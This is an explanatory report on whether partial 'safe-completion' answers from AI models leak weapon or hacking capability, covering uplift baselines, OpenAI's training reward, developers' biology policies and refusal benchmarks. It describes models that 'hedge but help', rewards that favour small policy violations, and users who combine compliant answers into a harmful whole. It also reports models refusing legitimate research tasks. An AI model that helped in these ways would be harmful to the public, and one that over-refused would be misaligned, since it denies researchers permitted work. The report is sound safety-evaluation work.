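# Whether Partial AI Answers Leak Hazardous Capability in Biology, Chemistry and Cybersecurity

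## What does it mean for a partial answer to leak capability?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about virology, industrial chemistry and computer security. Most people who ask about these subjects are students, researchers, engineers or curious people. A few may want to hurt someone, and their intent is seldom clear from the question. The companies that build the models address this partly by training them to follow a safety policy, a set of written rules on what a model may say about each sensitive subject.

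For some years, safety training taught AI models to either answer a risky question fully or refuse. In August 2025, OpenAI described a third option, which it had built into GPT-5, where the model answers in general terms and leaves out anything a person could act on directly. But general answers may still bring a malicious person closer to building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. If they do, they leak capability, even though each answer follows the rules.

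Suppose someone asks a chatbot how an ordinary door lock works and why some locks are easier to open without the key. The person could be a homeowner, a novelist, a hobbyist or a burglar. This is a *dual-use request*, meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and the asker's intent is unclear. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether such a request is harmful depends on who made it and why, which the text of the request doesn't show. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of a question about igniting fireworks, which might come from someone preparing a holiday display or building explosives.

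A *hard refusal* declines the lock question and gives no substantive help. A full answer names the tools, describes the movements and explains what to do when the lock won't open. A *partial answer* falls between the two. It might explain that a key lifts a row of pins to the right heights, and that cheap locks have looser parts than expensive ones. It stays on the topic but omits *operational detail*, which is content someone could act on directly, such as steps, quantities, working code or the fix for a failed attempt. Partial answers are one kind of *safe completion*, a reply that helps as far as the policy allows and withholds the rest. A safe completion may also change the subject slightly, for instance to choosing a better lock.

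*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's method, includes a real policy line of this kind. If asked about car thieves' most effective strategies, the model may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods. The test is whether a response would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. If the person has stated a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

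### Helpful compared with what?

Whether the partial answer helps a burglar depends on what the burglar would otherwise have had. *Uplift* is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the next best source. If *p* is the chance of success with the model and *b* the chance with that other source, uplift is *p* − *b*, though researchers often report the ratio *p*/*b* instead. The two measures can give very different impressions. For example, a rise from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 is a gain of three percentage points but also a fourfold increase. *Leakage* is uplift towards a harmful goal that comes from answers the safety policy allows.

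Locksmiths argued about baselines long before computers. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) answered people who thought it wrong to discuss the weaknesses of locks in public. It argued that rogues "are very keen in their profession" and knew a good deal about lock-picking before locksmiths began to discuss it. Since *b* was already high for burglars, open discussion gave them almost nothing. This reasoning is sound for working burglars but weaker for a person who has never picked a lock and has just thought of trying.

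An AI model can be compared with more than one baseline. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic compares its models with what it considers the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. Another possible baseline is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that an open release adds to what existing alternatives already pose. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal net risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework also criticizes most evaluations for still not making this comparison systematically.

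A small test shows how much the open-weight baseline can matter. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked six models a routine question about how a laboratory reagent removes human cells from clinical samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their reports between 60% and 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of the two best reports cost five cents. The asker could therefore quickly get elsewhere what the refusal withheld. But the test used only one question, on a harmless subject, which Quick both wrote and graded. It does not show whether open-weight models do as well on the operational detail that safety policies are meant to withhold.

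If each developer compares its new model only with models already on the market, every release can look harmless while the total danger rises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that companies have no shared baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can effectively recall published weights. The same partial answer might therefore show no uplift over this year's open-weight models but considerable uplift over a web search. Both results could be correct, so a report of "no uplift" is of little use unless it states the baseline.

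### Knowing and being able to do

Philosophers and sociologists of science use the term *tacit knowledge* for skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as the touch needed to pick a lock. Reading how a lock works does not teach that touch. Explicit knowledge is what can be written down in a book or a chatbot's reply.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that threat assessments give explicit knowledge far too much weight. In her main example, the institute that designed the Soviet anthrax weapon sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff still could not make it. Production took five years. The designers had to work alongside the staff at the plant, and adapting the process to the site took three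 more years of trials. If full instructions were not enough for a staffed state facility, a chatbot's overview seems unlikely to be enough either. Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that novices cannot tell when a model's guidance is wrong, because they lack the relevant background.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Part of this disagreement is over what "tacit" means. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on two of its open-weight models, describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The answers to its troubleshooting questions are known only to people who have tried the protocol. These answers are obscure but fit in a sentence,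 so a model can learn them and pass them on. A multiple-choice test cannot measure a different kind of tacit knowledge, the skill that the Soviet designers had to bring to Kazakhstan in person.

Trials with people suggest that the distinction between knowing and doing matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants working in a physical laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The gap between knowing and doing is probably narrower in cybersecurity, because someone can run working code without understanding it.

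Uplift also varies with what the person already knows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses three tiers of expertise from Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier work. Novices have a general education. Sub-experts know advanced theory in a relevant discipline but have no practical experience of weapons development. Experts have both the theory and the experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds the expert in a neighbouring field, who may use AI to fill a gap in knowledge, whereas specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

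A partial answer that gives only an overview could most help someone who has good laboratory or programming skills but doesn't know the particular subject, because they can supply the missing steps unaided. A novice may have no way to act on the overview, and a specialist already knows what is in it. Anthropic has concentrated its biological evaluations on non-experts. That is reasonable if the fear is that many more people become dangerous, but finding no effect for novices would not rule out an effect for everyone else.

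### Three ways to go wrong

When an answer helps someone do harm, the fault can lie in three places. People debating safe completion often conflate them, though each requires different evidence and a different fix.

The most obvious fault is a *policy violation*, in which the model includes operational detail it should have left out. For example, a reply about locks might promise to stay general and then list the tools and movements. Strictly speaking, this is not leakage, because the policy does not count the answer as acceptable. To find violations, someone has to read the answers against the policy, because counting refusals will miss them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of 18 leading models responded to dual-use biology prompts with a "hedge-but-help" pattern, which a simple count of refusals cannot detect.

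In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) went further and asked why violations happen. They took dual-use requests that a model had answered unsafely, showed the model each request again without its earlier reply, and asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a constrained one or a refusal. Choosing the unrestricted answer meant the model had failed to detect the risk, while choosing either of the others meant it had the right rule available but had not applied it. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, more often failed to apply the rule than to detect the risk. The test is indirect, since classifying a request is easier than writing a careful answer to it, but it suggests that a clearer policy alone would not prevent these failures to apply the rule, though better training or a filter on the output might.

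*Leakage from a single answer* is harder to see because the reply follows the policy fully and still helps the wrong person. For example, a remark that one class of lock has a known weakness contains no steps, but a burglar who can already pick locks can use it to choose a door. Checking the answer against the policy won't reveal this leakage, so researchers have to measure outcomes. They could give one group policy-compliant answers and another group only the baseline source, then compare how well both do on a harmless task that resembles the harmful one. Many trials don't make this comparison. In its bioweapons-planning study, for example, Anthropic gave participants a version of Claude with the safeguards removed, which measures the most the model could contribute rather than what a partial answer contributes. If this kind of leakage turned out to be large, the remedy would be to change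 the policy, since the model already follows it.

The last possibility is *accumulation*, in which several answers, each acceptable alone, add up to knowledge that the policy would have withheld if someone had asked for it directly. To show this, a tester would confirm that each answer passes by itself and then measure what a person or a program can do with all of them that it could not do before. The before-and-after comparison is essential because a set of encyclopedia articles also adds up to knowledge. A benchmark that scores one reply at a time, as OpenSafeIntent does, cannot detect accumulation. A developer cannot fix it by editing any one reply, short of refusing harmless questions. The remaining options use information beyond the single message, such as *account-level monitoring*, which judges misuse from a user's history across conversations, and *trusted access*, which gives vetted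 users answers that the general public does not get.

### The main positions

Developers who favour partial answers believe that giving less detail limits harm. Yuan and colleagues say that in biology, the help a malicious person gets depends directly on how detailed and actionable the answer is. If that is right, a general answer adds little risk and spares many honest people a refusal. The claim is plausible for a novice who needs instructions, but less obviously true for a skilled outsider who needs only direction.

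*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) counters that people can combine what they learn from separate answers, so a safety test should measure how much more someone can infer from a whole set of answers than they could work out beforehand. The paper also proves that any defence which caps this gain makes the model less useful to honest users.

Other critics doubt that abstraction reduces the risk of even a single answer. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, a language model that scored the severity of content judged 58% of high-level, on-topic answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The grader did not compare the answers with what a web search would find, so the result shows that abstract answers can contain risky material, but not that they provide uplift.

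A fourth camp thinks the restrictions do more harm to science than they prevent. An anonymous biologist argues in the guest post *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026) that whoever claims a technology is unusually dangerous must prove it, and that, given Chinese models, regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. There is evidence of harm to research. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones with a concealed threat. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that models refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threatening ones. Weidener and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such filters prevent meaningful uplift or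 mainly impede research.

Those figures count refusals, which partial answers are supposed to make rarer, so they are a weaker objection to partial answers than to the older method. The complaint still partly applies, because a researcher whose experiment has just failed wants to know how to fix it, and that requires the operational detail that partial answers withhold.

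## How are models trained to help without giving operational detail?

A language model first learns by predicting text, and at that stage it will continue a request for dangerous instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then shape its behaviour with further training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model to imitate example replies. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a grading program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Safe-completion training uses both steps, but most of what is new is in the scoring.

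OpenAI developed safe-completion training because refusal training had taught its models to react to how a question sounded. Yuan and colleagues put their fireworks question to o3, a 2025 model that OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse, and o3 designed a complete firing circuit. When they reworded the question to ask for the same information, o3 treated it as a weapons question and refused. The circuit would be equally useful to a bomb-maker under either wording, so safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead of the request. However, in 2026 Uppaal and colleagues still found models that changed their behaviour after a minor rephrasing.

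### Teaching a model the policy

The first half of the method comes almost unchanged from *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI used on its earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3. Before that, according to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), developers used written policies only to label example replies as good or bad. They did not give the model the policy text, so it could learn the rules only from the labels.

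Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety policy. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes out a *chain of thought* (working notes) before it replies, and trains it to be helpful without any safety examples. It then gives the model a set of sensitive requests, each preceded by the relevant part of the policy. The model writes notes that refer to the policy and a reply that follows from them, so nobody has to write the example replies by hand. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the poor attempts. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the examples and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, notes and replies. The model has to learn the rules to reproduce notes that cite them without the policy in the prompt.

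Yuan and colleagues kept this procedure and changed the instruction that goes with the policy. The old instruction told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new one offers three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if the model cannot safely meet even part of the request.

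The middle option is the partial answer, but the examples Yuan and colleagues print are closer to refusals. When asked about the fireworks, GPT-5 declined to give any figures. It referred the user to fire-safety codes and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to prepare a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with the numbers left out. In its notes, it had concluded that it "must refuse politely". The sample training conversation, about stealing a pair of earbuds, is also a refusal. This difference matters for leakage because an overview of the subject might reveal more than a referral to a licensed professional, which reveals almost nothing. Both count as safe completions, and Yuan and colleagues do not report how often their models gave each.

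### The reward and its arithmetic

In the second half of the method, the model practises on sensitive requests, and two grading models score each reply. One scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Borderline and minor violations fall in between. The other scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the person asked, or indirectly, by offering a good alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

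*r* = *h* × *s*

Because the method multiplies the scores, a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. If it added them, a very helpful reply could score well despite being unsafe. The invented scores below show how the formula ranks different replies to one dual-use request.

| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| High-level answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
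| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Among the first three replies, the high-level answer scores highest by a wide margin, as OpenAI intends. Refusing everything, the simplest way to be safe, earns very little. But the full answer earns twice as much as the bare refusal, so a model that found no better reply would learn to give the full answer rather than refuse. Scoring severe violations at zero prevents this for the worst answers, but not for those the grader considers less serious.

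The borderline answer scores higher than all three. It adds some detail that the policy does not quite allow, which lowers its safety score by a fifth but raises its helpfulness by half. Any reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 would beat the high-level answer as long as its safety score stayed above 0.67. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the two scores only penalises small violations. Training will therefore favour them whenever the added helpfulness more than makes up for the lower safety score.

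The penalty for saying too much also shrinks as the compliant answer becomes less helpful. Suppose a reply can gain 0.1 in helpfulness by saying slightly too much. If the compliant answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness, the extra detail raises the reward only if safety stays above 0.89. If the policy leaves so little to say that the compliant answer scores 0.3, safety only has to stay above 0.75. The incentive to say too much is therefore strongest on requests where nearly everything useful is operational. In biology and cybersecurity, those are likely to include the most dangerous requests, where the penalty should be largest.

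How much this happens in practice depends on how steeply the safety score falls as answers become more detailed, which Yuan and colleagues do not say. If the grader gave the borderline answer 0.5 instead of 0.8, its reward would be 0.45 and the high-level answer would score higher. The credit for indirect help also weakens the incentive to add detail, because a model that finds a really good alternative can score well without going near the limit.

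OpenAI could have avoided the problem by scoring every violation at zero, so that the borderline answer earned nothing. But one careless phrase would then score the same as a full set of instructions, and a model that was going to break the policy anyway would have no incentive to do so mildly. Yuan and colleagues also cite Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that scores how harmful replies are and tries to keep that score below a set limit. They note that Anthropic reported an approach similar to their own for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which preferred replies that both follow the policy and help more, but without an explicit formula of this kind.

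None of these adjustments would deal with leakage, which comes from answers that break no rule. When a reply fully complies with the policy, *s* is 1 and the reward is *h*. Training then pushes the model towards the most helpful reply the policy permits, with no penalty if that reply also helps someone with bad intentions. Including such help may even raise the reward, because a fact that is useful to a burglar is often useful to a novelist too. Making the reply more abstract does not reliably prevent leakage, since Uppaal and colleagues found that abstract answers can still be unsafe.

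The reward also doesn't account for what a user accumulates across answers. Both grading models score one prompt and one final response, so if someone asks ten questions in ten conversations and each answer complies, each earns its full reward regardless of what the ten provide together. The helpfulness grader in OpenAI's evaluation receives the whole conversation but is instructed to score only the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, warns that users can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful cyber operation. OpenAI therefore assesses that risk at the level of the whole operation, which a reward for a single reply can't capture.

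### How much help is too much?

The safety score is only as good as the policy behind it. Under OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing, the model judged the request and refused if the user seemed to want "advice or instructions" for a crime. Yuan and colleagues think this was right for the first version of GPT-4, in 2023, but too crude for later models that can reason about difficult cases. The newer test is whether the reply would provide "meaningful facilitation".

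The policy assesses facilitation along several dimensions, including procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and ideation. For a burglar, procedural guidance would be the steps for opening a lock, and troubleshooting would be explaining why the last attempt failed. Sensitive data might be the entry code to a particular building. Ideation would be suggesting a plan, such as what sort of building to try.

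Procedural guidance and troubleshooting fit the usual idea of operational detail, but ideation doesn't, because a suggestion can be one general sentence without any steps. That sentence can still be exactly what someone planning harm was missing, so including ideation in the policy implies that a high-level reply can facilitate harm. But the policy still allows high-level or generalised help, and the grader has to reconcile the two.

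A second difficulty is that the test depends on whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier" to harm. Taken literally, this requires measuring uplift, which a grading model cannot do from the request, the reply and the policy alone. The grader presumably relies on visible signs of operational content, such as quantities and ordered steps. Those signs are reasonable evidence of danger when the asker is a novice, but a grader relying on them would miss a brief hint that redirects an expert.

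Refusing anyone who states a harmful purpose, as the policy also requires, makes sense but only stops people who announce what they are planning.

### What the 2025 experiments found

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons, both with models that OpenAI has since replaced. In the first, a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion, but both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The second compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It is more realistic but harder to interpret, because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable.

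The test set contained about 9,000 anonymised prompts from real ChatGPT use. Two thirds concerned illicit activity, which includes biological weapons and hacking, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, and tended to choose "malicious" in doubtful cases. Automated graders then judged whether each reply broke OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

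GPT-5 Thinking scored nine percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts and ten points higher on malicious ones. The controlled experiment is better evidence that the training method itself made a difference. In that experiment, safe completion also improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts.

Helpfulness rose as well. In the controlled experiment, the largest gain, of more than one point, was on malicious prompts. The size of that gain has a lot to do with the scale. A hard refusal scores 1, some safety advice scores 2, and a concrete alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. Partial answers also score 3, so a score of 3 doesn't show whether the model gave an overview of a dangerous subject or only offered a safe alternative.

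On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment broke the policy slightly more often than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were probably low in severity. One would expect this pattern from a reward that penalizes small violations only lightly, but a single small difference does not prove that the reward caused it.

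OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o on two categories of illicit request, which OpenAI credits to safe completion. It did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the sexual-exploitation replies and found that they did violate the policy, but at low severity.

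#### Severity and biology

Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade the harm of the unsafe replies as negligible, low, moderate or high. The grader did not see OpenAI's policy and considered how serious the harm could be and how likely it was to happen. In both comparisons, the safe-completion models' unsafe replies were milder.

The tests were repeated on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where a fully detailed answer could have been highly actionable. The set also included some harmless questions that only looked risky. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 3.7% were high in harm and 11.0% moderate, for a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3. These percentages are shares of each model's unsafe replies, not of all its replies.

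The benefit in biology was more modest in the controlled experiment, where the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful than the refusal model and equally safe. GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3 on the same prompts, so part of its safety gain may have come from its other improvements. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completion training works especially well with stronger models, which could also explain the difference.

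#### Human ratings

Automated graders can miss the same problems as the models they grade, so OpenAI also hired human reviewers. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which reply. They used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
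| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of replies with the worst safety rating fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when OpenAI asked them to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

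These results are good evidence that ordinary people prefer the new replies and find them no more dangerous. But the reviewers had a record of good work on office tasks, and Yuan and colleagues say the ratings reflect the general public's view of safety. A virologist might notice a useful hint in a reply that looks vague to most people.

The automated measures have a similar weakness. The policy grader shows whether a model followed OpenAI's rules, and the severity grader gives a model's estimate of how much harm a reply might do. Neither measures uplift, because nobody compared what people could do with these replies to what they could do with a search engine. Yuan and colleagues also report severity only for replies that failed the policy check, so their severity figures do not cover leakage, which comes from replies that passed.

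### How OpenAI scores GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had made the "safe completion rate" its main measure in this part of its safety reports. For GPT-5 it had called the equivalent measure "not_unsafe", a clearer name because a reply passes if the policy does not disallow it. A bare refusal therefore counts as a safe completion. The measure now covers a model's actions as well as its words, because models increasingly use software on a person's behalf.

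OpenAI built the main test from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly and ran it without the public product's additional filters, so the scores do not show how often Astra fails in ordinary use. A separate test checks whether the model refuses harmless requests, because a model could get a perfect score on the main test by refusing everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the combined result as a Pareto improvement over earlier models, meaning that Astra did better on one test without doing worse on the other.

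The biology results do not quite fit that description. The table gives OpenAI's scores for biology and cybersecurity, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe requests: safe | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Biology, dual-use requests: safe | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Biology, benign requests: not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Cybersecurity, real chats | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
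| Cybersecurity, synthetic agent tasks | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Cybersecurity, agent tasks based on real use | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Astra gave unsafe replies to 3.0% of dual-use biology requests, down from 8.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2% of benign requests, up from 1.1%, which OpenAI acknowledges is a slight regression. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. In cybersecurity, Astra did better than Sol on agent tasks based on real use and slightly worse on real chats.

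OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter biology policy, which the company can switch on in high-risk situations. Under this policy, Astra gives safe completions to a wider range of dual-use requests. It scored 0.977 under the stricter policy and 0.970 under the standard one, but the scores are not comparable because a reply that passes under one policy might fail under the other. A developer can raise its safe completion rate by improving the model or by relaxing the rules, and readers cannot tell from the rate alone which has happened.

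*GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary on the forum LessWrong, says Astra scores near the maximum in every category of the main test except gore. The commentary treats safe completion as a "mundane" safety problem that depends mainly on whether a model is smart enough to work out the right response. If so, the scores should keep rising as models improve, but they would still measure only how well the models follow the policy.

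Safe completion also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. The same commentary quotes OpenAI's warning that tests can underestimate these abilities when the model refuses or only partly answers dual-use questions. OpenAI corrects for this by detecting refusals and counting them as correct answers, which gives a cautious upper estimate. A partial answer is probably harder to detect than a refusal, because it can look like an answer from a model that lacks the detailed knowledge.

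SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results with its own. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. SecureBio counts a reply as a "soft" refusal if a panel of models judges that it does not really answer the question. A high-level overview that complies with OpenAI's policy could therefore count as a failure to refuse, so the remaining 17.1% of replies are not necessarily dangerous. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the replies that were not refusals varied substantially in risk.

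## Where is the line drawn in biology and chemistry?

How much a compliant answer can leak depends on what the policy allows. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), published two months before GPT-5 was released, says the company trains its models to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable bioweapons. On dual-use subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, the models give the general public "high-level insights that support expert understanding" and leave out enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. OpenAI singled out step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work as risky in the wrong hands.

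The policy therefore helps experts on purpose, even though OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5 included novices and also experts who want help with known biological threats. Withholding detail protects much less against these experts than against novices.

### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes three main categories of biological content. The table shows how OpenAI's models should treat each category for the public and for organisations the company has vetted.

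| Category | What it covers | Public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating agent, such as a virus | No actionable detail | Detailed answer |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable laboratory work, computer-based research or the purchase of materials | Answer | Answer |

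These categories apply to content, so a question and its answer can fall into different ones. A model can give a partial answer to a request for high-risk help by replying with a low-risk overview. OpenAI's definition of low-risk content requires only that the overview not *directly* enable the work. A trained virologist who learns from an overview which of two approaches is more promising might save months, even if the overview doesn't directly enable the work.

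The high-risk category explicitly includes help with vaccines and medicines, so someone developing a vaccine gets the same outline as everyone else unless OpenAI has vetted their organisation. Stating a harmful purpose, however, leads to a refusal. It is sensible to treat good and bad intentions differently, because anyone can claim to be developing a vaccine.

Even a program built for the purpose has difficulty applying the categories. OpenAI uses a separate monitoring model to classify GPT-5's replies into them. On a deliberately difficult test, which included borderline cases between high and low risk, the monitor caught 84% of the content it should have flagged, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Ordinary conversations should be easier to classify, but the borderline cases are the ones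 that matter for partial answers.

OpenAI concedes that "certain dimensions of high risk content" may leak because experts disagree about dual-use technologies. It considers this risk small because the policy is cautious, and expects unnecessary refusals to be more common than leaks.

By September 2026, OpenAI's published restrictions were broader. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says its monitors also block help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, including help the model itself has not learned to refuse. Examples include troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, scaling up a restricted process and improving certain work with toxins. Toxins do not replicate, so the high-risk definition in the GPT-5 card would not have covered them.

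Astra's test results help explain the concern about troubleshooting. OpenAI asked PhD biologists to write out procedures they had used, and then to write questions about what had gone wrong in a failed attempt. Astra answered 48% of the 156 questions correctly. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 36%, the score needed to rank in the top fifth of the 12 human experts it tested. People stuck on a failed experiment cannot easily find troubleshooting advice in a published paper, so withholding it probably removes more uplift than withholding a standard protocol would.

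### Known weapons and new ones

Developers also publish *capability thresholds*, which set out how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. A threshold shows which harms the developer is trying to prevent, though it doesn't specify what a given answer may contain. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the thresholds of the three largest American developers.

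Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue existing biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns experts and novel weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the model reached a lower "alert" threshold, and Google added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's current safeguards are also aimed mainly at known threats, though the company has begun to prepare for more capable models. At a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, it discussed generating creative ideas and novel designs as bottlenecks, alongside practical help in the laboratory.

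A rule based on the level of detail, such as a line between conceptual and actionable content, is easier to defend for known weapons than for new ones. History books already describe the general idea behind a known weapon, so a would-be attacker lacks the practical detail, which a partial answer withholds. With a new weapon, the attacker lacks the idea itself, so a single general sentence could be the most valuable part of the answer. Today's main worry is novices and known agents, but developers expect new weapons to be the next one.

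### BioTIER, an outside attempt to fix the line

Each developer draws its own line and publishes only part of its reasoning. SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra, has tried to draw one that any developer could adopt. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains who should get an answer to each prompt.

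| Tier | Prompts | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top: the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Middle: dual-use biomedical research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Answer verified researchers only |
| Open: ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to the boundary | 144 | Always answer |

BioTIER sorts prompts mainly by subject and by how bad the worst outcome could be, whereas OpenAI's policy relies more on how actionable an answer is. The two often lead to the same result, as with a conceptual question about how viruses evolve, which belongs in BioTIER's open tier and whose answer OpenAI would count as low risk. But BioTIER's top tier also includes some fairly conceptual prompts, which OpenAI's policy might allow a model to answer in general terms.

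For the top tier, Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the material from training data as well as refusing requests, so that models never learn it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a similar approach for specialised biological models, with five levels of control over pathogen data and no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data. They cite two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left out viral data. Later training on viruses that infect humans restored some of Evo 2's ability. Both models work with genetic or protein sequences, however, and a chatbot trained on most of the internet may be able to infer a missing topic from related ones.

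#### How models scored

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, giving each model every prompt ten times. As in SecureBio's test of Astra, a panel of AI models judged the replies that no filter had blocked. A reply counted as an answer if it included some of what the user had asked for, even if it was incomplete, and as a refusal if it gave general information instead. Partial answers can therefore count as either, depending on how general the question was.

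On the 398 prompts in the top and middle tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts. Eight Claude models each refused more than 90%, compared with the 82.9% that SecureBio later measured for GPT-6 Astra.

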